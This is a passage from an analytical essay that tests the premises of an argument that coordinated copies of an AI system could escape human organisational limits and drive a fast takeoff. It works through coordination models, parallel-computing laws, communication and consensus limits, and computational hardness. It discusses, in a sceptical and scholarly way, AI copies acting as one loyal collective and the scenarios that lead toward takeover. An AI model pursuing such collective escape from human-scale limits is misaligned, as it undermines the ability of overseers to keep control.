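*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, though that figure comes from other research and the comparison is rough. A group gains much less from averaging its forecasts when their errors are so highly correlated. If all forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, averaging *n* forecasts reduces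 the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, to *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* of one forecaster's. Averaging ten forecasts therefore reduces the variance to 28% if the correlation is 0.2 but only to 79% if it is 0.77, and at 0.77 no number of forecasts can bring it below 77%.

Voting has a similar problem. In a test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors probably explain only part of this gap, since the vote also included weaker models.

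Different models make partly different errors. Across 500 calculation problems in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlation between two models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so a mixed team could correct some mistakes. But choosing models from different companies may not be enough. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker's errors were no more independent when it came from another model family. The benefit of a team seemed to depend on how much the models' errors overlapped. Replacing a single judge with a team gained 10 percentage points when errors overlapped least and 3 when they overlapped most, though the study compared only six set-ups.

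All these studies compared different models, and copies of one model should be at least as similar. An operator could train the copies differently to make their errors more independent, but that would make it harder for them to pool what they learn and could weaken their common goal. A firm of identical copies would be easier to keep united but worse at catching its own mistakes.

### Handing over a full working state

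A new copy can start with everything in its original's context window, but combining the results of many copies is harder. Suppose a window holds a million tokens, the word fragments that models read, and a hundred copies each write 200,000 tokens of notes. The notes total twenty million tokens, twenty times what one copy can take in. If each copy sends a summary of 5,000 tokens, the summaries fill half the window and leave out more than 97% of the notes. Each copy has to guess which details the others will need, and a copy that reads the summaries depends on those guesses, as Williamson's executive did.

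Copies of an AI might preserve more meaning by exchanging internal numbers instead of text, but those numbers also use memory and computing power. The copies could instead build what they learn into their weights, which would free the context window. To do that, they would have to keep learning while they work without losing older skills, and researchers have not shown that AI systems can do this reliably at scale.

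### What exists today

The table separates what operators can already do from what the larger claims require.

| Advantage | Available today | Still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Models read several books in seconds | Equally fast work in the physical world |
| Processing speed | More computing buys faster or more parallel reasoning | Gains that keep pace with the computing spent |
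| Working memory | Models have memorised large parts of the internet | A window that holds a large organisation's current work |
| Moving between machines | Operators can run the same model on different computers | Moving a system while it runs, without interruption |
| Exact copying | Operators can copy weights and saved working states | Recombining copies after they have learned different things |
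| Shared learning | Machines pool adjustments to the weights during training | Copies that continually learn from each other at work |
| A common goal | Operators can give copies the same weights and instructions | Loyalty that survives different tasks and specialised training |

Premise 2 is strongest when the copies have just started, because they then share their weights, memory and instructions. Patel's firm and Dai's economy also require the copies to stay consistent with one another after months of different work, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

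## A model linking coordination to the size of an organisation

If copies of an AI system coordinated better than people, they could presumably work in larger teams. But a larger team is useful only if each member produces more as part of it. Imas and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a model of how coordination affects both the size of an organisation and the output of each member. As the number representing coordination approaches 1, the best size for an organisation goes to infinity, while output per member changes much less. They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

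### The formula term by term

In the worked example, firms need both coding and writing, for instance to build and document software. Each worker, human or AI, has separate scores for coding, writing and coordination.

A firm's competence, *L*, is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, although the ordinary average is 5. Writers have the reverse scores and also get 1.8. The firm's coordination, *y*, is the ordinary average of its members' coordination scores, and coders and writers all score 0.75.

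In a firm of *m* members, output per member is

*F*/*m* = *L* × *e*^(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*), where *φ* = 1.75.

The factor after *L* is the gain from dividing the work. It equals 2.4 for one person and 4.5 for six, and it never exceeds *e*^1.75, or about 5.75, because finer specialisation helps less and less. The next factor is the gain from building on colleagues' work, which grows faster with firm size when coordination is better. The final factor, 1/(1 + *m*), represents attention, which each member must split among more colleagues as the firm grows.

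The last two factors multiply to (1 + *m*)^(*y* − 1). If *y* is below 1, this product shrinks as the firm grows, so the strain on attention outweighs the help from colleagues. If *y* is above 1, the product increases with the firm's size.

For six coders, the three factors after *L* are 4.48, 4.30 and 1/7, and their product is 2.76. Each coder produces 1.8 times that, or about 5.0. Twelve coders produce a total of 57.2 in a single firm and 59.5 in two separate firms of six.

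### Finding the best size

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log *L* + *φm*/(1 + *m*) − (1 − *y*) log(1 + *m*).

At the size where output per member peaks, the slope of this sum is zero:

*φ*/(1 + *m*)² − (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*) = 0.

Multiplying by (1 + *m*)² gives *φ* = (1 − *y*)(1 + *m*), so the best size is

*m*\* = *φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1.

Below this size, another member adds more through the division of work than the firm loses in attention, while above it the loss is greater. When *y* is 1 or more, the slope is positive at every size, so there is no best size.

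Human specialists with *y* = 0.75 do best in firms of 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 members. The formula gives about 57 members at *y* = 0.97, the score of the most skilled human coordinators in the example, and 174 at *y* = 0.99.

Competence, *L*, does not affect the best size, because it multiplies output by the same amount at every size. A firm with three coders and three writers averages 5 in each task, so its competence is 5 instead of 1.8. Output per member rises from 5.0 to 13.8, but the best size is still six. Imas and colleagues call this gain from complementary skills "mosaic intelligence". Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026), a newspaper column about the work, reports that complementary pairs performed 32% better than random pairs in a test of 100 people in six fields. Identical copies of one AI model can't gain from each other in this way.

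The best size can be misleading, as the coordinators show. They score 1 for both coding and writing. Adding one to a firm of three coders and three writers raises the average coordination to 0.78 and the best size to seven. The firm's total output rises from about 83 to 91, but output per member falls from 13.8 to 13.0 because the coordinator is weak at both tasks.

### Large changes in size, small changes in output

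The table gives output per member as a multiple of competence. Its figures are calculations from the formula, not measurements of AI systems.

| Average coordination *y* | Best size | Output per member at the best size | Output per member in a team of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.58 | 2.88 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.94 | 3.80 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 5.01 |
| 1.00 | None | Approaches 5.75 | 5.75 |
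| 1.05 | None | No ceiling | 11.5 |
| 1.60 | None | No ceiling | About 22,900 |

Improving coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 makes the best team 29 times larger but does not quite double output per member. Doubling the members' competence would raise output per member slightly more, and the team could stay at six. Improving coordination further, from 0.99 to 0.999, would make the best team ten times larger again, with 1,749 members, and would raise output per member by about 5%.

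As long as *y* is below 1, output per member can't exceed 5.75 times competence. That figure overstates the benefit of teamwork, because a member working alone produces between 2 and 2.4 times competence when *y* is between 0.75 and 1. Working in a team can therefore multiply each member's output by at most about 2.4.

The peak is also nearly flat when coordination is good. At 0.99, a team of 20 produces only about 5% less per member than a team of the best size, 174, and a team of a million only about 7% less. An experimenter who saw output per member stop rising would have trouble locating the true peak, and a manager who ignored the best size would lose little output per member.

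The best size also doesn't limit how many copies can do useful work. Total output in the example always rises when a firm adds members, even past its best size. An operator could also run many teams of the best size side by side, which is how industries grow in the model when AI coordination is below 1. A million copies with *y* = 0.75 would produce about fifteen times as much in separate teams of six as in one team. Using separate teams is an easy way to avoid this loss when work splits into independent pieces, but it doesn't help with a problem that all million copies have to solve together.

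### Crossing the threshold

Imas and colleagues call AI supercooperative when its coordination is above 1. Output per member then has no upper limit. In a large enough market, one firm can make everything more cheaply than several firms could, so production concentrates in it. They describe this as a phase transition that removes the limit on firm size that Coase asked about.

At the threshold, output per member changes less sharply than the best team size. A team of a thousand copies with *y* = 1.01 produces about 14% more per member than a team of 174 with *y* = 0.99. At *y* = 1.05, the term that grows with size is (1 + *m*)^0.05. With a million copies, this term is about 2, which doubles each copy's output from 5.75 to 11.5 times competence. Doubling output per member again would require a team about a million times as large. At *y* = 1.60, it would require a team a little more than three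 times as large.

Any rise in *y* that leaves it below 1 is an escape in the weak sense. The middle sense requires *y* to be at least 1. At exactly 1, each new member still raises output per member, but the total gain is bounded. Nothing in the model corresponds to the strong sense.

The weak escape can be worth more than the middle one. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 nearly doubles output per member, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 adds far less unless the team is enormous. So evidence that AI had crossed the threshold would not be enough to support premise 4, the claim that better organisation gives an advantage large enough for a fast takeoff. We would also need to know how far above 1 the coordination was and how many copies could be run.

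A million copies working as one team at 1.05 would produce only about four times as much as a million equally competent copies in separate teams of six at 0.75. That gain is substantial, but small compared with the millionfold gain from having the copies. Still, a fourfold gain in research output could matter a great deal if it came early and the results improved the next generation of AI.

### Teams that include people

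Because *y* is an average, a few people can hold back a team of excellent copies. Suppose the copies have a coordination of 1.05 and the people 0.75. If one member in five is a person, the average is 0.99, and the team's best size is again 174. The average stays above 1 only if people make up less than a sixth of the team.

An AI system that depended on human colleagues for a fifth of its work might therefore not get the unlimited returns that its copies could achieve alone. But this effect may be smaller than the model implies, because the model uses the same average for a team whether the people take part in every exchange or work in a separate group that rarely needs to consult the copies.

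Replacing people with AI can also speed up a firm's growth. When AI coordinates better than people but its coordination is still below 1, improving it makes larger firms worthwhile. Coordination matters more in a larger firm, so the firm replaces some people with AI, which raises its average coordination and makes an even larger firm worthwhile. Imas and colleagues call this the size amplifier. If AI coordinates worse than people, replacing them lowers the average, and the firm grows less than it would from the improvement alone.

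### Four regimes of AI

Imas and colleagues combine competence and coordination into four regimes.

*Minimal AGI* (artificial general intelligence) at least matches the average person, assessed alone, in both competence and coordination. It does not beat the best human at every task, and its coordination is below 1. In the example, a firm made up of copies of this AI does best with about seven copies, each producing 4.9. Balanced teams of human specialists produce 13.8 per member, so people can still outperform an AI that is as good as the average individual.

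*Supercompetent AI* beats every person at both tasks but has not crossed the coordination threshold. With task scores of 12 and the same coordination as before, each copy produces 35.2, about seven times as much as a minimal AGI. The best firm still has about seven copies.

*Supercooperative AI* has coordination above 1 but does not beat the best person at every task. In the example, the AI copies have the modest competence of minimal AGI but a coordination of 1.60. One giant AI firm takes over a market with practically unlimited demand. In a smaller market, all-human firms survive alongside firms that mix people and AI.

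*Artificial superintelligence* beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above 1. In the example, it scores 12 on both tasks and has a coordination of 1.05. A giant firm again takes over the large market, but human specialists keep some work in the small one.

The apparent strength of the supercooperative regime depends heavily on the choice of 1.60 for coordination. By the formula, eleven of those modest copies working together would each produce more than a supercompetent copy does in its best team. If their coordination were 1.05, which also counts as supercooperative, they would need a team of about 160 billion to reach the same output per member.

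### What the model takes for granted

Imas and colleagues call the example's formula "a little 'ad hoc'". Their general model allows other formulas, and the threshold is still 1, but the particular sizes and ceilings change. For example, if *φ* were 1 instead of 1.75, coordination of 0.99 would give a best size of 99, and the ceiling below the threshold would be 2.7 times competence.

The model also doesn't solve Williamson's puzzle of why merged firms can't carry on as before. It assumes that a merged firm has to work as a single unit, so in the model twelve coders produce less in one firm than in two firms of six.

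The model also does not explain what determines *y*, which matters more for the argument about escape. Imas and colleagues deliberately leave out the internal hierarchy, messages and checking that would make a team coordinate well or badly. They give reasons why *y* might exceed 1 for AI, such as exact handovers between copies and knowledge that the whole organisation can use once one part has it, but these reasons don't yield a value for *y*. The early estimates they cite for teams of current agents, between 0.48 and 0.68, are well below the threshold of 1.

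The model also treats coordination as a property of the workers, but coordination must depend partly on the task, as Brooks's pairs do. If the structure of most difficult tasks kept *y* below 1, perfect copying would produce only a weak escape. The model cannot rule that out, so it does not establish premise 3, that no other limit binds near human scale.

Output is also different from the quality of reasoning. A firm that doubles output per member makes twice as much of the same product, but the claim about escape is partly that many copies could solve problems that no person or human organisation can. Producing more easy results does not show that they could produce a hard proof. The model also leaves out time. A large team may be worthwhile because it finishes sooner, even if each member produces less, and Imas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for current agents ignore this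 benefit.

Finite demand can stop a firm's growth long before limits on coordination do. In the small example market, buyers want at most 200 units, and fewer than four copies of the artificial superintelligence could supply all the output the market ends up with, so a giant team would be unnecessary. In some of the model's scenarios, firms grow suddenly when AI crosses the threshold, then shrink as its coordination improves further, because fewer copies can satisfy the market. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent what they call a firm singularity.

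One proposal is to measure how output changes as the number of identical copies of an AI system grows while each copy's computing power stays fixed. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) present coordination thresholds to general readers as a trigger of economic transformation, alongside AI skills. Imas notes that most benchmarks do not yet track coordination.

Such measurements would still need care when applied to much larger organisations. The general model assumes that a very large firm's output grows as a fixed power of its size. In the example, that power is *y*, whether there are a thousand copies or a billion. Because of this assumption, output per member grows without limit when *y* is above 1. Suppose instead that the power were 1.05 up to a thousand copies but fell to 0.95 beyond that, perhaps because the copies' work had become too varied for them to follow.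 Output per member would then peak at a thousand copies, and tests on teams of a few hundred would not reveal the peak.

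## Coordination limits that hold for any group of processors

Premise 3 of the argument for escape is that, once copies of an AI system have replaced people, no other limit takes effect near human scale. Computer scientists and economists have found several limits on shared work that don't depend on who does the work. These limits appear only when several processors share a task, unlike the limits from hard computational problems and chaotic systems, which affect even a single processor. Each depends on specific assumptions, and a team that can change them can often avoid the limit.

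### Steps that have to wait

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, doubted that linking many processors would make computers much faster. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for "housekeeping", or managing data, and that share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a specially built machine might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its level. Since housekeeping seemed to proceed one step at a time, he estimated that parallel processors could work at most five to seven times as fast as a single one.

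His paper contains no equations, but others turned the argument into a formula. Suppose workers have to do a share *s* of a task step by step, its serial fraction, and can split the rest evenly. *N* workers then finish faster than one worker by a factor of

*N*/(1 + *s*(*N* − 1)).

For example, a project might take one worker 100 days, 5 of them for steps that must be done in sequence. Twenty workers would need 9.75 days, a hundred would need 5.95 and a thousand about 5.1. No team could finish in less than 5 days, so a serial fraction of 5% caps the speed-up at a factor of 20.

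Premise 3 is false for a task like this, because the limit becomes significant at team sizes that many companies exceed. Each extra worker also lowers output per worker, which rules out escape in the middle sense. But the cap on a team's speed is a multiple of one worker's speed, so faster workers raise it. A copy working ten times faster would finish the project alone in 10 days, and a large team of such copies would need little more than half a day. Amdahl similarly concluded that effort on parallel processing would be wasted without almost equal progress in sequential speed. Faster copies can therefore achieve a weak escape even when adding more copies would not.

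A team can also start some steps early. If a test has ten possible results, ten copies can each assume a different result and begin the next step, and the team keeps the work of the copy that assumed correctly. Covering every combination of results takes a hundred copies for two tests and a million for six, so a team can get only a few steps ahead this way.

### Problems that grow with the team

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to break the cap. His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three simulations, of stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, on a machine with 1,024 processors. With serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200, but the team achieved 1,016 to 1,021.

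The difference arose because the team had not kept the problems the same size. People with a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, instead of running the old one faster. The extra detail adds work that processors can split, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays about the same.

Suppose a thousand processors finish a job in 100 minutes, spending 5 on serial steps and 95 on work they can split. A single processor would need 95,005 minutes, or about 950 times as long. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), press articles suggested that the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law. But *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two laws' formulas define the serial fraction differently. Gustafson measured it on the parallel machine, where it is 5% in this example. Amdahl's formula uses the serial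 share of the single processor's time, which is about 0.005% here, and also gives a speedup of about 950.

Gustafson's reply removes the cap from any task that is worth doing on a larger scale, as long as the serial part doesn't grow too. It doesn't help a team that wants a particular result sooner. A thousand copies of an AI could analyse trials at playgrounds all over the country, but they couldn't finish a summer-long trial in Milwaukee any earlier. Research includes both kinds of work, which may partly explain why progress grows less than proportionally with the number of researchers working at once, an effect called the parallel penalty.

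Even in Gustafson's formula, output per worker never rises as the team grows. In the example, each of the thousand processors achieves 95% of what it would achieve alone. Total output can grow without limit, but this is not escape in the middle sense.

### Queues and updates

Amdahl's formula leaves out the time workers spend keeping one another informed. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, includes it in a formula for how much work *N* workers do compared with one:

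*N*/(1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1)).

The number *a* represents contention, the time workers lose waiting for something they have to use in turn. The number *b* represents coherency, the time they spend making sure everyone has the same information. For AI copies writing software, contention might arise because only one copy at a time can add its changes to the shared program. The copies would also spend time on coherency, because each has to learn what the others have changed. The time spent on coherency grows with the number of pairs of workers, and Gunther compares it to Brooks's observation about late software projects.

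If *b* is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's. If *b* is above zero, total output peaks at √((1 − *a*)/*b*) workers and then falls. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.0001, output peaks at about 99 workers, who do the work of 25. A thousand workers would do the work of only about eight. This limit is stricter than the one in the worked example from Imas and colleagues, where total output always rises as a firm adds members.

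The table shows how the peak changes. These are calculations from the formula with illustrative values.

| Contention *a* | Coherency *b* | Workers at the peak | Work done, compared with one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 99 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 0.000001 | 990 | 45 |
| 0.02 | 0 | No peak | Approaches 50 |
| 0.002 | 0.0001 | 100 | 46 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 500 |

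Copies that shared information more easily would have a lower *b*. Cutting *b* a hundredfold makes the best team ten times larger, from 99 to 990, but less than doubles its output. The coherency term adds about 1 to the denominator at both peaks, while the contention term, which is roughly *aN*, rises from about 2 to about 20. The larger team spends most of its time in the queue, and even perfect sharing would not raise its output above 1/*a*, or 50.

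Shortening the queue gives a similar gain without a larger team. If *a* falls to a tenth and *b* stays the same, a hundred workers do the work of 46. Better sharing raises output as much as it raises the best team size only when there is no queue, as in the last two rows. The best team size is therefore a poor guide to output, as in the model from Imas and colleagues.

Amdahl's and Gunther's formulas both describe a worst case. Gunther derives them from a model in which machines break down and wait for a single repairer, with all of them needing the repairer at the same moment. Suppose each of twenty machines needs the repairer 5% of the time. Amdahl's formula gives them the output of about ten machines, but if they took turns perfectly, none would wait and they would do the work of twenty. Gunther says staggering requests can "defeat" Amdahl's law. In this model, however, the ceiling stays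 at twenty, because the repairer would have no time for another machine.

Redesigning the task can help more. Gunther lists parallel text search as a task with neither kind of overhead and updating shared database records as a task with both. A million copies of an AI system could search a library for a phrase almost independently, but they would have to coordinate to edit a single plan. Giving each copy its own part of the plan would lower both kinds of overhead, as modular design does for human teams.

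When *a* and *b* are positive, output per worker falls from the second worker onwards, so the formula rules out escape in the middle sense for any task it fits. But *a* and *b* are estimated by fitting the formula to measurements, which sometimes show output growing more than in proportion to the number of workers. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, accepts that such gains appear with Hadoop, software that spreads data processing over many machines, but compares the apparent benefit to perpetual motion. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) adds that the formula can imitate these gains if *a* is negative, but cannot explain how output grows with size in cities. The formula also treats workers as interchangeable, so it leaves out the benefits of specialising.

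### Combining a million reports

Some decisions depend on information from every part of an organisation. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors of limited capacity. He measured an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision.

Suppose an organisation has to find the best of a million proposals, and each worker can compare two at a time. In the first round, half a million workers can eliminate half the proposals. Each later round can at best halve the number again, so the search takes at least 20 rounds, however many workers there are. Van Zandt's *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994) gives this result for processors that share one memory and communicate for free, so perfect sharing between copies of an AI system would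 not remove the limit. In Radner's model, each message takes extra processing time.

If each worker can compare only two proposals at a time, finding the best of a million takes at least 20 rounds, however many workers there are. No organisation can combine everything instantly, so superhuman organising ability would not free an AI system from this limit entirely. But the limit is very loose. A single worker would need 999,999 comparisons for the same task, and a large enough group could handle a trillion proposals in only 40 rounds. Workers that could compare a thousand proposals at once would need only two rounds for a million, so an AI with a large context window might do much better than people.

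Delay matters more when the facts keep changing. Van Zandt and Radner's *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1999) assumes an "iron law of delay", under which a decision can use only a limited amount of recent information. If each step combines two items, a decision can use at most 1,024 items less than eleven steps old, however many staff are hired and even when a million sources report at every step.

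The same idea offers an answer to Williamson's puzzle of why ten firms can't merge and carry on as before. Van Zandt and Radner imagine firms that must each choose the better of two projects. A thousand firms with one manager each can do this in one period. If they merge to find the best thousand of all two thousand projects, comparing pairs takes at least ten periods. The merged firm could leave the choices to its divisions, but Van Zandt and Radner argue that it would then be separate firms again.

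Organisations can also divide a decision between levels. In Van Zandt's model, a head office distributes resources among shops whose needs keep changing. If it handles 1,024 shops directly, it relies on information that is 14 periods old. If it instead divides the resources among 32 divisions, each of which distributes its share among 32 shops, the divisions can use information that is 9 periods old. However, the head office then has to use older information, with a total delay of 18 periods, and the number of calculations rises by about 4%.

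In this model, the best size for an organisation falls when conditions change faster. If managers cost nothing, the best size has no upper limit, but head office's decisions become less valuable as the organisation grows. Very cheap AI copies would come close to that case, and might run an enormous organisation in which central direction added little. Delay does not always make large organisations less efficient. Van Zandt and Radner point out that information from one part of an organisation may help another, and that independent swings in demand partly cancel out.

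### The cost of messages

Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, assume that people need time to absorb what others send them, and that they need less time if they specialise in one type of information. Working together is then efficient when specialising saves more time than communicating takes. This condition does not rule out any of the three senses of escape. AI copies read quickly, so teamwork takes them less time, but a copy already good at every part of a job may gain little from specialising. In the model, individuals delegate only when they are overloaded, so a fast copy might do best to work alone on a job that would need a team of people.

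Larger jobs can overload any agent. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) model teams of agents that have limited context windows, lose information in messages and make similar errors. An agent with a window of a million tokens can read reports of 5,000 tokens from at most 200 others. Two levels of such agents could handle 40,000 reports and three levels 8 million, but each added level may lose more information.

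In a simple case of their model, agents answer a yes-or-no question in groups of three, each group passes its majority vote up a level, and errors are independent. If more than one vote in six flips between levels, the answer from a tall enough hierarchy is no better than a coin toss. Below that rate, weak answers can become more accurate as they move up, until accuracy stops rising. Extra levels then add work without improving the answer, which rules out escape in the middle sense for this kind of task.

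Larger groups can tolerate more garbling. Longer messages can reduce garbling but fill the window sooner. Shared errors make voting less useful, especially among copies of one model. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions only in simulations built on the same assumptions, so the threshold for real agents could be quite different.

Processors may need to exchange a minimum amount of information even when their messages are perfect. In 1979, the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the theory of communication complexity, in which two parties each hold part of the information needed to answer a question and can calculate as much as they like. The measure is only the number of bits they have to exchange in the worst case.

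For example, two copies working on a project with a million files might want to know whether they have changed any of the same files. To guarantee a correct answer, they must exchange about a million bits in the worst case, roughly enough for one copy to send its complete record of which files it changed. Even if they accept a small risk of error, the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of files.

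In practice, the copies may need to exchange far fewer bits. If each copy has changed only ten files, it can send the numbers of those files in about 200 bits. For some other questions, accepting a tiny risk of error greatly reduces the communication needed. For example, two copies can check whether they have the same version of a long document by comparing short random fingerprints of it. Even a million bits would take only about a thousandth of a second to send over a fast connection, whereas a person would need hours to read them out. Communication complexity therefore rules out escape in the strong sense but still allows a great deal of escape in the weak sense.

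Similar limits apply to larger groups. Patarasuk and Yuan's *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* establishes the minimum amount of data that machines must exchange when each holds part of a calculation and all of them need the combined result. It also presents a method that reaches this minimum on certain networks. Once a group uses such a method, better organising ability can't reduce the amount of data exchanged. To exchange less, the group would have to combine less data or combine it less often.

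### Agreeing when a machine may have failed

Copies that share a goal still have to agree on decisions, such as which of two versions of a program to release. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that they cannot always be sure of reaching agreement. The theorem assumes that every message eventually arrives but may take any length of time, that machines may run at any speed, and that one machine may stop without warning. Under these conditions, any method that makes no random choices and never lets working machines decide differently may run forever without reaching a decision.

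A slow machine looks the same to the rest of the group as one that has stopped. If the others wait for its message, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead, the message may arrive later and change the situation. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed that some pattern of delays can always keep the group undecided. Identical weights don't help, because a copy's weights contain no information about whether another copy has stopped.

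The result covers the worst case, not how often it occurs. If messages have a known maximum delay, a machine that stays silent for longer must have failed. Fischer and colleagues note that solutions already existed for systems that run in step. Methods that use random choices can also reduce the chance of endless delay to zero. Real systems often treat a machine as failed after a fixed time, at the risk of excluding one that was only slow.

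A team can also reduce how many decisions it has to agree on, for instance by putting one copy in charge of each file. The theorem therefore rules out only the strong sense of escape, since it shows that perfect coordination is impossible under its assumptions. It does not limit team size or imply that output per member must fall.

### Distance

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so a message takes about 0.1 seconds to cover 20,000 km, roughly halfway around the world. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, that would feel like about 17 minutes, and waiting for a reply would feel like more than half an hour. If the mind became twice as fast, the wait would feel twice as long. Better cables would not help much, because even light in a vacuum would need 0.067 seconds to cover the same distance, which would feel like about 11 minutes.

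The simplest remedy is to keep the copies close together. Two copies joined by 100 metres of fibre could send each other a message in half a microsecond, which would feel to them like five thousandths of a second. But a very large collective might have to spread out, because a single site can supply only so much electricity. Its members could still cooperate over long distances, much as people do by email, but they would have to plan their work so that they seldom needed a quick reply.

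Distance lengthens every other kind of waiting. If each of the 20 rounds needed to combine a million reports included a message halfway around the world, the signals alone would take two seconds, or more than five and a half hours at the fast minds' speed. An organiser could avoid most of this delay by combining reports within each region first and sending only the results abroad. Signal delay therefore rules out escape in the strong sense, but it doesn't set a limit near human scale, because any human organisation would need far more than two seconds.

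## Limits on computing and predicting, and how near people are to them

Some tasks need almost no coordination. If a million copies of an AI system were trying to guess a password, each could try its own share of the possibilities, and they would need to communicate only when one succeeded. Output per copy would hardly fall as the team grew. But they might never find the password, because there could be too many possibilities to try. Better coordination would not remove a limit like this, so it counts against premise 3, the claim that nothing else binds near human scale.

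Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would hold for any superintelligence. The table's right-hand column adds some of what each limit leaves open.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, computing without energy, unlimited memory in a finite space | Far more computing per watt than today |
| Real time | Learning the result of an experiment before it has run, unless a simulation is precise enough | Running more experiments at once and choosing them better |
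| Physical manipulation | Building every logically possible arrangement of matter, or building anything instantly | Building faster than people do |
| Ignorance | Exact prediction and control from incomplete, imprecise measurements | Better measurements, and plans that allow for surprises |
| Complexity | Exact solutions to every case of a hard problem with affordable computing | Good approximations and easier cases |
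| Logic | A method that proves every mathematical truth, or decides for every program whether it will stop | Settling many particular theorems and programs |

The physical limits on computing are very far from human scale. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one watt could power more than 10^20 erasures a second, far more than any present-day chip can perform on that power.

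Genewein and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from a list of such limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. A cure for ageing need not break any law of physics or logic, but whether a superintelligence could find one soon depends on how many trials it would need and how long each would last.

### Hard problems

Suppose a planner has to make 60 yes-or-no choices, and each choice affects whether the others are good. There are 2^60 possible plans. If one computer could check them all in a month, a million computers could handle 80 choices in about the same time, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Ten years of the growth that Genewein and colleagues describe would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to add 33 choices.

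Extra computing can achieve more with a better algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives running times for the best methods on two problems. Finding which of *n* bills add up to an exact total takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, so a millionfold increase in computing adds about 40 bills. Finding the shortest round trip through *n* cities, the travelling salesman problem, takes roughly 2^*n* steps, so the same increase adds about 20 cities.

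Some problems have a structure that makes them easier to solve. One is finding a round trip that visits every junction exactly once in a road network where roads cross only at junctions. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the problems whose minimum solving time is conjectured to grow roughly as 2 to the power √*n*, where *n* is the number of junctions in this case. If an algorithm took exactly that time, a million times more computing would raise the largest network it could handle from 3,600 junctions to 6,400.

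The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) that this kind of hardness need not hold an AI system back. Most hardness results are about finding exact answers in the worst case, but a good approximation is usually enough, and many real cases are easier. An AI system also needs only a small advantage over its rivals. If a delivery firm makes $5 of profit on every $100 of revenue and its costs are proportional to distance, shortening its routes by 1% saves nearly $1 and raises its profit by almost a fifth.

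Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example that supports him. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had shown that no other route could be more than 69 units shorter, out of a total of 855,597. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer, to prove that no shorter route existed. Anyone who had used Helsgaun's route in the meantime would have lost nothing by not having the proof.

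But the same example counts against a large AI advantage. Helsgaun's route was already the best possible, so a superintelligence could not have found a shorter one. If good approximations are easy to find, people may already have found them.

An approximation is no use when only the exact answer will work, as with the secret key to an encrypted message. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A million machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and a key with one wrong bit would not decrypt the message. An intruder would do better to look for a flaw in the software or persuade someone to hand over the key. Gwern's reply therefore depends on whether solving an easier problem would serve the same purpose.

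### A conjectured limit that failed

Computer scientists have not proved that most of these problems are hard. Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (the P versus NP question). Researchers have relied on unproven assumptions instead, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used assumptions appeared to fail.

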